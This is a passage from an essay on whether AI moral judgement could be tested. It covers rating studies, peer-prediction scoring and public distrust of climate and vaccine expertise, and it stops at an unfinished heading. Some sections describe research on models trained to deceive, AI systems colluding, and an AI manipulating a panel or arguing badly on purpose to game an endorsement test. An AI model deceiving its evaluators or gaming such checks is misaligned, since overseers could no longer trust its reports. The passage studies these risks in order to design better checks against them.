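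A current AI system also cannot take the test on past cases, because its training data is full of condemnations of slavery. A developer could train a new model only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it condemned slavery, but a success would mostly be evidence about the training method. People would have to wait generations to test today's system on today's controversies.

The fourth test is *agreement among independent reasoners*. Nobody needs to know the right answer to use it, but the reasoners must be right more often than wrong. Suppose 11 people think independently about a yes-or-no moral question. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 25%. Morality has no independent check that would show which case applies. Writers in ancient societies that had little contact with one another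 accepted slavery, so agreement can reflect a shared interest or a shared blind spot. The test also requires independence, which AI systems trained on similar texts lack.

All four tests can give people some reason to reject an adviser, but only the last two could identify someone with better moral judgement than the testers. Those two work only if the testers already know that they can trust later opinion or the reasoners' judgement.

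### What high ratings for AI advice mean

Another approach is to ask people which moral advice they prefer. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates and GPT-4 why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and showed it beside GPT-4's to 286 American adults, without telling them that a machine had written any of the answers.

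The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, but not more compassionate. On average, they agreed with GPT-4's answer in about two more of the ten pairs than they did with the student's. After they learned that a chatbot had written half of the answers, 80% correctly identified GPT-4's answer in more than half of the pairs.

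Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT models' moral reasoning with that of humans in two studies, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary Americans. In the second, 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column *The Ethicist*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. In their preprint, as quoted by Scientific American, the researchers concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

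The raters in those studies were laypeople, who might miss a subtle mistake. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included business students and a panel of academics and clergy. The study used 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing so that style would not reveal which advice was whose. Rated one at a time, GPT-4's advice and Appiah's did equally well. When people had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made that comparison, so that result could easily be luck.

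A second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 laypeople, tested how much the source of advice matters. One group chose between AI and a human expert before seeing any advice, and picked AI for 27% of the dilemmas. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and considered the AI's more useful 47% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels, and the figure rose to 54%. The first group was asked a slightly different question, which may explain part of the gap between its figure and the others. The last two groups read identical texts, so the seven-point difference between them came from the label alone. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) likewise found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them.

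All the models in these experiments are old, and current ones would probably get higher ratings. That still wouldn't demonstrate moral expertise, because a system without it might be rated just as highly. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so Aharoni's participants must have preferred GPT-4 for how it explained the verdict, not for reaching a better one. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to that study, attributes the ratings to style, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the substance of the advice from its smooth delivery. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a model may write what people like to read, whether or not it is right.

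The raters also face the recognition problem. They can report only whether advice seems wise to them, and using experts as raters doesn't solve this, because someone has to identify the experts. Raters might even penalize a system whose moral views were far ahead of their time. If the public had rated moral advice in 1700, a system that condemned slavery would probably have lost to one that politely defended it.

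### Whether to defer to an expert one has found

Some philosophers think it would be a mistake for a layperson to accept an adviser's moral answers, even with good reason to think the adviser's moral judgement is better than their own. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) sets out several possible reasons, including that people should use their own *moral understanding*, their grasp of why something is right or wrong. A common example is a person who gives up meat because a reliable friend says eating it is wrong. The belief may be true, but the person can't explain it to anyone and won't know what to do about fish or eggs.

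*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but not bad. Someone who ignores reliable advice doesn't gain understanding by doing so, and may stay wrong. The reply seems especially strong in politics, where a person's mistakes usually harm others. A legislator who refuses to follow an adviser known to have better moral judgement puts their own moral development ahead of the people whom the extra mistakes would harm. The philosopher David Enoch defends deference on similar grounds, as a way to reduce the risk of wronging others.

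*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a rival explanation for the suspicion of moral deference. It argues that following someone else's moral judgement seems odd because we normally regard other people as no better placed to judge than we are. If that is right, deference should stop seeming odd once we can tell that someone is better placed.

Much of what looks like moral deference also raises neither problem. In the interview *Are there moral experts?*, McGrath distinguishes pure from impure deference. If a voter trusts an adviser's view that a tax is unfair because the adviser knows who pays it, the voter is deferring about facts, and the adviser's record on facts can justify that. The deference is pure only if the voter already knows all the relevant facts and still accepts the adviser's verdict.

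An adviser can also give reasons for its verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony if they work through it with the speaker instead of just accepting it. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo 2025) similarly holds that philosophers should help the public by showing the advantages and disadvantages of different moral theories, not by asking for deference. An AI system could do this for legislators without proving that its values were better than theirs, though the legislators would still need protection against one-sided persuasion.

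## Scoring judgements when the right answer is never revealed

People who rate moral advice can report only whether it seems wise to them, and no later event will show whether they are right. Economists and psychologists have nevertheless found ways to score such judgements. *Peer prediction* methods score a judgement by its statistical relation to other people's judgements instead of to the truth. If one of these methods worked for evaluative questions, an AI system could build a track record on questions that no outcome settles.

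### Paying for a prediction of someone else's answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains that rewarding people for agreeing with one another fails because it can discourage honest reports. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if buyers were paid for agreeing, this one would hide the bad experience. The paper proposes treating each report as evidence about what somebody else will report, and scoring the resulting prediction.

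Their example is about products, but the same numbers work for bills. Suppose half of all bills are fair. Readers call a fair bill fair 85% of the time and an unfair bill fair 45% of the time. Erin and Frank have both read the same bill.

1. Erin reports "fair" or "unfair".
2. The organiser calculates the chance that Frank will say "fair". It is 71% if Erin said "fair" and 54% if Erin said "unfair".
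3. Frank reports. Erin's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the organiser gave to Frank's answer. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better.

If Frank is honest, Erin can expect the following scores.

| Erin's real opinion | Erin says "fair" | Erin says "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Unfair | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Erin does best by being honest in both cases. Even if Erin thinks the bill is unfair, Frank will probably call it fair, so rewarding agreement would encourage Erin to lie. Under peer prediction, saying "unfair" leads the organiser to predict a 54% chance that Frank will say "fair", which is what Erin should believe. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

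But there are other equilibria. If all the readers say "fair" about every bill without reading it, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. Anyone who gave a different answer would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. So no reader has a reason to switch, and they all do better than honest readers, who average −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest making the readers fund one another's rewards, so that they can't all profit from colluding, and deciding which readers to compare only after all the reports are in.

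The organiser also has to know the percentages in advance. Without an answer key, nobody can count how often readers call an unfair bill fair. Miller and colleagues would estimate such figures from past ratings by sorting products into types according to how many people liked them, so that a type 7 product is one that 70% of people rate highly. For bills, this method would replace "fair" with "a bill that most readers call fair", and Erin's score would depend on how much her report revealed about the other readers.

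### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that doesn't require the organiser to know any percentages. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, people answer a question and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. A person who gives answer k receives

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of the group that gave answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is the person's own prediction. The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second is a penalty for predicting the shares badly. Prelec's formula can weight the second term differently, but this version weights both equally.

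Suppose ten people say whether prisoners should be allowed to vote. Three say yes and predict that 30% of the group will say yes. Seven say no and predict that 10% will say yes. The geometric mean of the ten predictions is 0.3^0.3 × 0.1^0.7, or 13.9%. The actual share was 30%, so "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.139), or 0.77.

| Answer | People | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
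| Yes | 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| No | 7 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who favours votes for prisoners will usually expect more support for the idea than its opponents do, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions vary. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

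Honest answers are useful, but a high score doesn't make an answer right. If many people in a town privately approved of persecuting a minority and were ashamed to admit it, approval would be more common than their neighbours predicted and would therefore score well.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to look for the truth, choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

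Most people in a group asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. The group therefore predicts more yes votes than it casts, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Weighting votes by confidence can't achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model in which ideally rational people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

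| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right. The predictions differ because of what people know about the two cities. In the model, 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. It isn't, so the actual vote is 67%. People don't know which case they are in, so their predictions fall between the two figures and average 81%, which is above the actual vote. Columbia is the capital, and 67% vote yes, but only 17% would if it weren't, so the average prediction falls below the actual vote.

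The researchers tried the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of modern artworks. Across 490 items, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The artworks show how the rule can choose the right answer when only a minority gives it. Few works sell for more than $30,000, so people hesitate to guess that a particular one did. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, and a majority of the panel had only a 10% chance of doing so. The rule in effect accepted "expensive" once about a quarter of the panel had voted for it.

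Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for claims that nobody can verify, such as what a different policy would have caused. The rule seems promising if a minority of economists know something important about a wage rise and know that most of their colleagues have missed it. But every question in the experiments had a known answer, and Prelec and colleagues warn that the rule can pick the wrong answer if people's evidence is misleading.

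### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, designed *reciprocal scoring* for causal questions and forecasts that would take decades to check. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group's median is 300,000 deaths, a forecast of 280,000 misses by 20,000 and a forecast of 350,000 misses by 50,000. The penalty is the square of the miss, so the second forecast's penalty is about six times larger.

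A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and unbiased can do no better than to work out and report the most likely true answer. But as with the readers who call every bill fair, other equilibria take less effort. If everybody expects everybody else to submit the first figure from a web search, submitting that figure scores best. Karger and colleagues argue that choosing people who care about their reputation for accuracy makes this less likely.

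The first test of reciprocal scoring used ten questions whose answers arrived within weeks, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. It randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One could win $100 for accuracy, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, their typical scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast.

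In the second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated in summer 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID policies would save. They had to imagine that the government adopted each policy immediately, so that they would not treat a mask mandate as a sign of a worsening epidemic. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

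Later research supported some of these rankings, including the low value of banning only large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. No study could check the exact estimates, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths, and those predictions were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two skilled groups can make the same mistake without communicating, so these groups' agreement about the policies is only moderate evidence that they were right.

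In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief, though they said the differences were small. The method can give people a good reason to do this. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know will get a worse score for using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Larger teams would not help an AI system that noticed something no human could, because each person's chance of finding it would be zero.

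### Using peer prediction on language models

Evaluators could instead compare an AI system with other AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does this with a small model as the scorer. The scorer estimates the probability that one model would give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate minus that of the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that knows the right answer can often help the scorer predict weaker models' mistakes, but a model that doesn't know it is less help in predicting the answers of one that does.

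The researchers used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that had earned high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the model used for scoring was about one-sixtieth its size. When small models judged answers directly, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the difference grew. That is encouraging for laypeople, who would also be much less capable than the systems they assess.

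The models are old now, but a more important limit is that every question had a definite answer, including those on law and philosophy. Qiu and colleagues hid the answers from the scorer and used them afterwards to measure accuracy, so their results don't cover contested values. Even on factual questions, AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, and an answer containing a shared mistake would help the scorer predict what the other systems say. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover models that collude. When participants start with different beliefs, it also requires a large pool of participants and scorers whose beliefs are representative of one population. The beliefs of a system with unusual moral insight may not be.

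### An AI that is right when everyone else is wrong

All these methods reward information about other people's judgements. This helps when the truth influences those judgements, as when some Pennsylvanians say Harrisburg is their state capital because it is, but it helps much less in finding an AI system that is right about justice when everyone else is wrong.

Suppose such a system correctly judges that a bill is unfair and that 90% of readers will call it fair. Under the peer-prediction scheme with Erin and Frank, its expected score is −0.63 if it answers "unfair" and −0.43 if it answers "fair". The better it understands the public's mistake, the more clearly it can see that an honest answer will lower its score. Miller and colleagues compare a similar problem to that of the "yes-man", an employee who has private information about what the boss thinks and shades the report to match. They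 suggest letting raters report such information separately. The system could then say that the bill is unfair and that 90% of readers will disagree, but only the 90% prediction would affect its score.

The surprisingly popular rule looks more promising because it can select a minority answer. In a poll in 1700 where 2% of people said that slavery is wrong, the rule would select their answer if people predicted, on average, that fewer than 2% would give it. In Prelec's model, predictions fall short in this way because people know that an answer attracts more votes when it is true. If people's views on slavery came entirely from custom and self-interest, the same 2% would have condemned it whether or not it was wrong. Accurate predictions would then match the vote, and the rule would select neither answer.

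Moral insight may sometimes resemble knowing that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, in that a few people see the truth and understand why others miss it. But fanatics also believe that they see what the majority misses, and they also expect to be outvoted. If everyone else predicted no dissent, a lone AI system's condemnation of slavery might count as surprisingly popular, but so might a lone crank's call to enslave more people.

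### Waiting for a considered verdict

The methods so far use people's present opinions, which may be hasty or ignorant. *Delayed endorsement* scores an evaluative judgement by whether a chosen judge accepts it after more time, information and debate. This could reward a system that disagrees with everyone today, if people would agree with it on reflection. It resembles asking whether someone condemned slavery before most people did, except that the test takes a month of reflection instead of a century.

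For example, an AI system might answer 1,000 questions about whether particular laws are unjust, and give the probability that a panel of citizens will agree with each answer after a month of hearings. The organisers then draw 50 questions at random, put them to panels and calculate the system's Brier score. The system can't predict which questions will be drawn, so it has an incentive to answer all of them carefully.

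In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried a small version of this with claims from a book about the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted the probability that a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would assign to each claim after investigating it, and she investigated only a sample. The trial tested whether forecasters could anticipate a careful person's conclusions about historical facts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a related use of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's judgements on questions such as how insightful an explanation is.

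Random checking makes it practical to cover many questions, but it doesn't reduce the number of verdicts needed to compare two good systems. Detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score takes roughly 385 questions. One panel spending a month on each would need 32 years, so the organisers would need dozens of panels.

Delayed endorsement replaces an evaluative question with an event question that anyone can check, "Will this panel agree after a month?" But people can still disagree about who should judge. A panel of libertarians and a panel of progressives might both reflect carefully and reach opposite conclusions about a minimum wage. A system that predicted both perfectly would show that it understands both groups, but each side could still reject the other's panel. Choosing panels by lot would seem fairer to most people, but a panel drawn this way from the slaveholders of 1700 might have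 defended slavery after a month of debate.

Voters could avoid this dispute by each asking the system to predict what they would think after reflection. A good record at such predictions would give a voter some reason to take the system's advice, at least if they trust their considered judgement more than their first impression. It would not give the voter's neighbour any reason to accept the same advice.

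Reflection also *may not converge*. A panel might accept a judgement after a week, reject it after a month and accept it again after a year. Its verdict might also depend on which argument it heard first, as the answers of professional philosophers sometimes do. Organisers can test this by giving several panels the same material in different orders. If only 60% of the panels accept a judgement, even a perfect forecaster will have an expected Brier score of 0.24 on it, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50%, so such questions could not reveal superhuman judgement. Even if all the panels agree, they may share a prejudice.

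### Bringing about the endorsement

A persuasive AI system could also make its own predictions come true. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that a panel will come to see a tax as unjust, and then spends a month answering the panel's questions. If the panel agrees, the system gets an almost perfect score, whether it predicted well or talked the panel into that view. Miller and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which an admissions committee member can veto any applicant. If that member rates an applicant badly and then vetoes them, the outcome will always match the rating.

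This *self-fulfilling endorsement* is a serious risk because AI systems already out-argue champion debaters. A system could influence a panel without speaking to it. If millions of people use the system every day, it may change public opinion while the panel is still deliberating. A longer delay gives people more time to reflect but also gives the system more time to influence them.

Organisers could seal the system's predictions and keep AI out of the hearings. The panel would then have to rely on arguments that humans can find. If the system is right for reasons no human would have thought of, the panel may never discover them, and the system will lose marks for its best insights.

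A compromise is to let the system argue but assign its side at random, so that some panels hear it argue that the tax is unjust and others hear it argue that the tax is just. If 85% of the first group of panels and 80% of the second concluded that the tax was unjust, the system's arguments would have made little difference. If the figures were 85% and 20%, the verdict would mostly reflect which side the system had argued. The test requires the system to argue equally hard for both sides, because a system biased toward one verdict could pass by arguing badly for the other.

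## Why the public rejects expertise that has been demonstrated

One premise of the argument for demonstrability is that laypeople who see the result of a good test have good reason to accept it. Human experts have passed some demanding public tests, and large parts of the public still don't believe those experts. Climate science and COVID-19 vaccines in the United States are probably the best-documented cases.

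### Fifty years of warming projections

A climate projection gives the warming to expect if greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, called *forcings*, change in a certain way. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming later observed. It included early papers found to give both a projected temperature and the forcings behind it, along with the main projections from the first three reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Ten projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too warm and three were too cool. On a second measure, the amount of warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 matched.

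The second comparison is fairer, because climate scientists can't be expected to predict how much coal people will burn, but it is harder for a layperson to check. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists maintain, puts the warming since 1984 at 0.23°C per decade. The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 paper projected 0.29°C, about a quarter too much. That scenario assumed stronger forcings than occurred, and it matches the observations once Hausfather and three colleagues adjust for this. Anyone can look up the temperatures, but the adjustment depends on specialists' estimates of the forcings. One of the four works at the NASA institute whose model Hansen used, so a suspicious reader could object that the climate modellers are checking their own work.

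Climate modellers have also had failures. Models from the early 2000s did not predict how quickly Arctic sea ice would shrink, according to RealClimate (2025). The latest models show, on average, about 25% more warming since 1970 than thermometers do, and Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* explains that the IPCC corrected for this in its projections. Sea-level projections from the 1990s closely matched 30 years of satellite measurements, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The overall record is still strong evidence of competence, since someone who predicted no warming in 1970 would have been wrong in every decade since.

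Specialists also agree with one another. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) sampled 3,000 of 88,125 climate-related papers at random and found four whose abstracts expressed doubt that humans are causing the warming. The figure of over 99% counts every other paper as part of the consensus, including those that took no position, so it is probably a better measure of how rare published dissent is than of how many scientists have checked the evidence themselves.

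The public is much less united. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 46 percentage points in every Pew survey since 2016. In the early 2000s, however, majorities of both parties blamed human activity, according to Gallup polls cited in Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*. Republican acceptance therefore fell while the projections were coming true.

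### Vaccines and deaths

The first COVID-19 vaccines came with better evidence than almost any policy has. Pfizer's 2020 trial randomly assigned about 43,000 people to receive either the vaccine or a placebo. In the placebo group, 162 people developed the disease, compared with 8 in the vaccine group.

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter records from 2017. It used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would have died without the pandemic, then compared those estimates with actual deaths. Until the end of March 2021, the excess was about the same in both parties. Over the next nine months, when every adult could get a vaccine, deaths were 25.8% above the expected level among Republicans and 18.1% among Democrats,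 a gap of 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 9.3).

The timing of the gap and its greater size in counties where few people were vaccinated suggest that differences in vaccination caused it. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated. The gap was mostly in Ohio, and Democrats did worse among people aged 65 to 74. Republicans may also have differed in health or in how much they mixed with other people. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2021. Between 2020 and 2022, disease killed about 0.2% of the very liberal and about 1.3% of the very conservative, and COVID-19 did not account for the whole difference. Elder and O'Brian also found that people on the right trust their own doctors less, though they don't claim that this caused the deaths.

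The parties moved further apart on vaccination after the worst of the pandemic. Among Americans over 65, the gap was only 15 points in 2021. By late 2024, 84% of older Democrats but about 30% of older Republicans had received the latest vaccine or expected to, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't plan to get another COVID shot* (2024). In KFF's *Poll* (2025), 59% of Republicans said they would definitely not get that autumn's shot. Refusing a fifth dose is a less clear rejection of the evidence than refusing the first, since most people had some immunity by then and the later doses had no trial like the one in 2020.

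Health officials also made mistakes that anyone could see. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks because they were not effective, and in April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that everyone wear one. In March 2021 the CDC's director said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. The agency qualified this within days, and that summer vaccinated people were catching and spreading the Delta variant. None of this contradicted the trial, which measured whether people fell ill, not whether they could infect others. But a layperson who heard all these statements from the same officials would have had trouble telling which rested on a large experiment.

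*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. In October 2025 it was 65%, compared with 90% of Democrats, whose views had hardly changed. The question was whether scientists act in the public's best interests, so someone could answer no and still think that scientists know their subject. The 65% is still a majority, and 76% of Republicans consider government spending on research worthwhile, so most have not turned against science in general.

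### Rival explanations

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that people reject expertise to protect their standing in their group. One person's opinion about the climate has practically no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong one. If so, people who are good at reasoning should be better at defending their group's position. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of 1,540 Americans in which those who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided about climate risks. In a later experiment, people who were good with numbers were better at interpreting a table of results about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying guns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

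The Pew figures for 2026 fit part of this. The party gap on human-caused warming is a little over 40 points among people who didn't go beyond high school and about 70 among those with postgraduate degrees. But nearly all of the increase comes from Democrats, whose acceptance rises from 63% to 90%, while about a fifth of Republicans accept it at every level of education. Highly educated Republicans are more likely than others to blame natural patterns, which is closer to what Kahan would predict.

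The experimental evidence for politically motivated reasoning has weakened. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association in 2023 between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had also pointed out a flaw in the usual design. Educated partisans tend to start with more strongly opposed beliefs about the topic, and it is sensible to look harder at a result that contradicts a belief one has reason to hold. Political differences in how people read a table of data may therefore reflect their prior beliefs rather than a wish to fit in.

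A second possibility is that people reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In an experiment Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when it came with a free-market solution, but only 22% did when it came with regulation. The solution made no difference to Democrats. Dislike of the solution can't fully explain the rejection, because some people support the solution without accepting the diagnosis. In Pew's survey, only 14% of conservative Republicans thought that humans were mostly responsible for warming. Yet in a 2026 survey covered by EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, 45% of conservative Republican voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

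People may also follow party leaders, which would explain why opinions changed when the evidence didn't. Morning Consult (2025) found that 81% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans considered the COVID-19 vaccine important, a gap nearly twice as wide as for the measles vaccine. The Trump administration had backed the COVID-19 vaccine's development, but many on the right turned against it when the Biden administration distributed it. Among younger Republicans, KFF found that 39% of those who supported Trump's MAGA movement had received at least one dose, compared with 59% of the rest. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro played down the pandemic, and *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that excess deaths peaked higher in municipalities where more people voted for him. Such comparisons can't separate the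 leader's influence from other differences between places, but experiments with endorsements can.

The last explanation is that people respond reasonably to evidence but start with different levels of trust in its source. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that most studies of climate opinion can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning. Someone who dismisses a report to protect a belief gives a pollster the same answers as someone who dismisses it because they think its source is unreliable. As Levy argued about choosing experts, people mostly extend the trust they already have.

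### How one announcement can move people apart

Suppose a health agency runs a campaign declaring a new vaccine safe. Before the campaign, Gina and Hal both think there is a 50% chance that the vaccine is safe. They also agree that an honest agency would usually run the campaign only if the vaccine was safe. They think a deceptive agency would see little need to advertise a safe vaccine but would work hard to reassure people about a dangerous one.

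| Type of agency | Chance of a campaign if the vaccine is safe | Chance of a campaign if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 10% |
| Deceptive | 30% | 90% |

They disagree only about the agency. Gina thinks there is a 90% chance that it is honest, and Hal thinks there is a 20% chance. For Gina, the probability of the campaign is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 if the vaccine is safe

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is unsafe

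The likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.18, or about 4.7, which raises her probability that the vaccine is safe to 82%. For Hal, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.42/0.74, or about 0.57, which lowers his probability to 36%. Both have followed the rules of probability, and more campaigns of the same kind could move their probabilities further apart.

Beliefs move in opposite directions only if Hal suspects a cover-up. If he merely thought the agency would run the campaign whatever the truth, his ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50%. That kind of distrust is probably more common.

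Hal's conclusion is only as reliable as his 20% estimate. If he bases it on the agency's past reversals, he may be too harsh, but he has a reason. If he got it from a talk-show host with no record of being right, correct arithmetic doesn't make it more reliable. Either way, a better advertisement won't help, but evidence that he and Gina interpret the same way would. Suppose doctors whom Hal trusts check the trial data and report a result that he and Gina both consider 20 times more likely if the vaccine is safe than if it isn't. Hal's probability that it is safe rises to 92% and Gina's to 99%.

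### Telling people what experts think

If people reject a finding because they don't know that experts agree on it, telling them should help. Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). On average, participants guessed that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some then read that the figure is 97%.

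| Outcome | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.10 is tiny. If we picked one person who had read the message and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would have the stronger belief about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The estimate for public action is too small to distinguish from zero. People learned what scientists think but mostly kept their own opinions. The message did not backfire, even among people on the right or those who distrust climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and two thirds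 had degrees, so the general public may react differently.

Economists have had no more success persuading the public. In 2013 Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the views of a panel of leading economists with those of a representative sample of Americans and found an average gap of 35 percentage points. The gap was largest on the questions where the economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. For example, an economist asked about a tax may assume that the government will return the revenue as promised, which a voter may have good reason to doubt.

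Changing the messenger has worked somewhat better. In 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine by Republican politicians. These participants reported a 5.7% higher intention to get vaccinated than a group who saw a neutral message, and 7% higher than a group who saw an endorsement by Democrats. Bradley Larsen and colleagues then tested whether such an endorsement changed actual behaviour. In October 2021, they bought YouTube advertisements of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine and ran them in 1,014 randomly chosen counties. They estimated that the advertisements produced about 104,000 extra vaccinations, or only about 103 per county, at a cost of less than $1 each.

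These experiments support the idea that leaders' cues matter, and they show that such cues have little to do with demonstration. Trump's recommendation added no evidence about the vaccine to what the CDC had already given, and it would have been just as persuasive if the vaccine had been useless.

### Whether people would treat an AI differently

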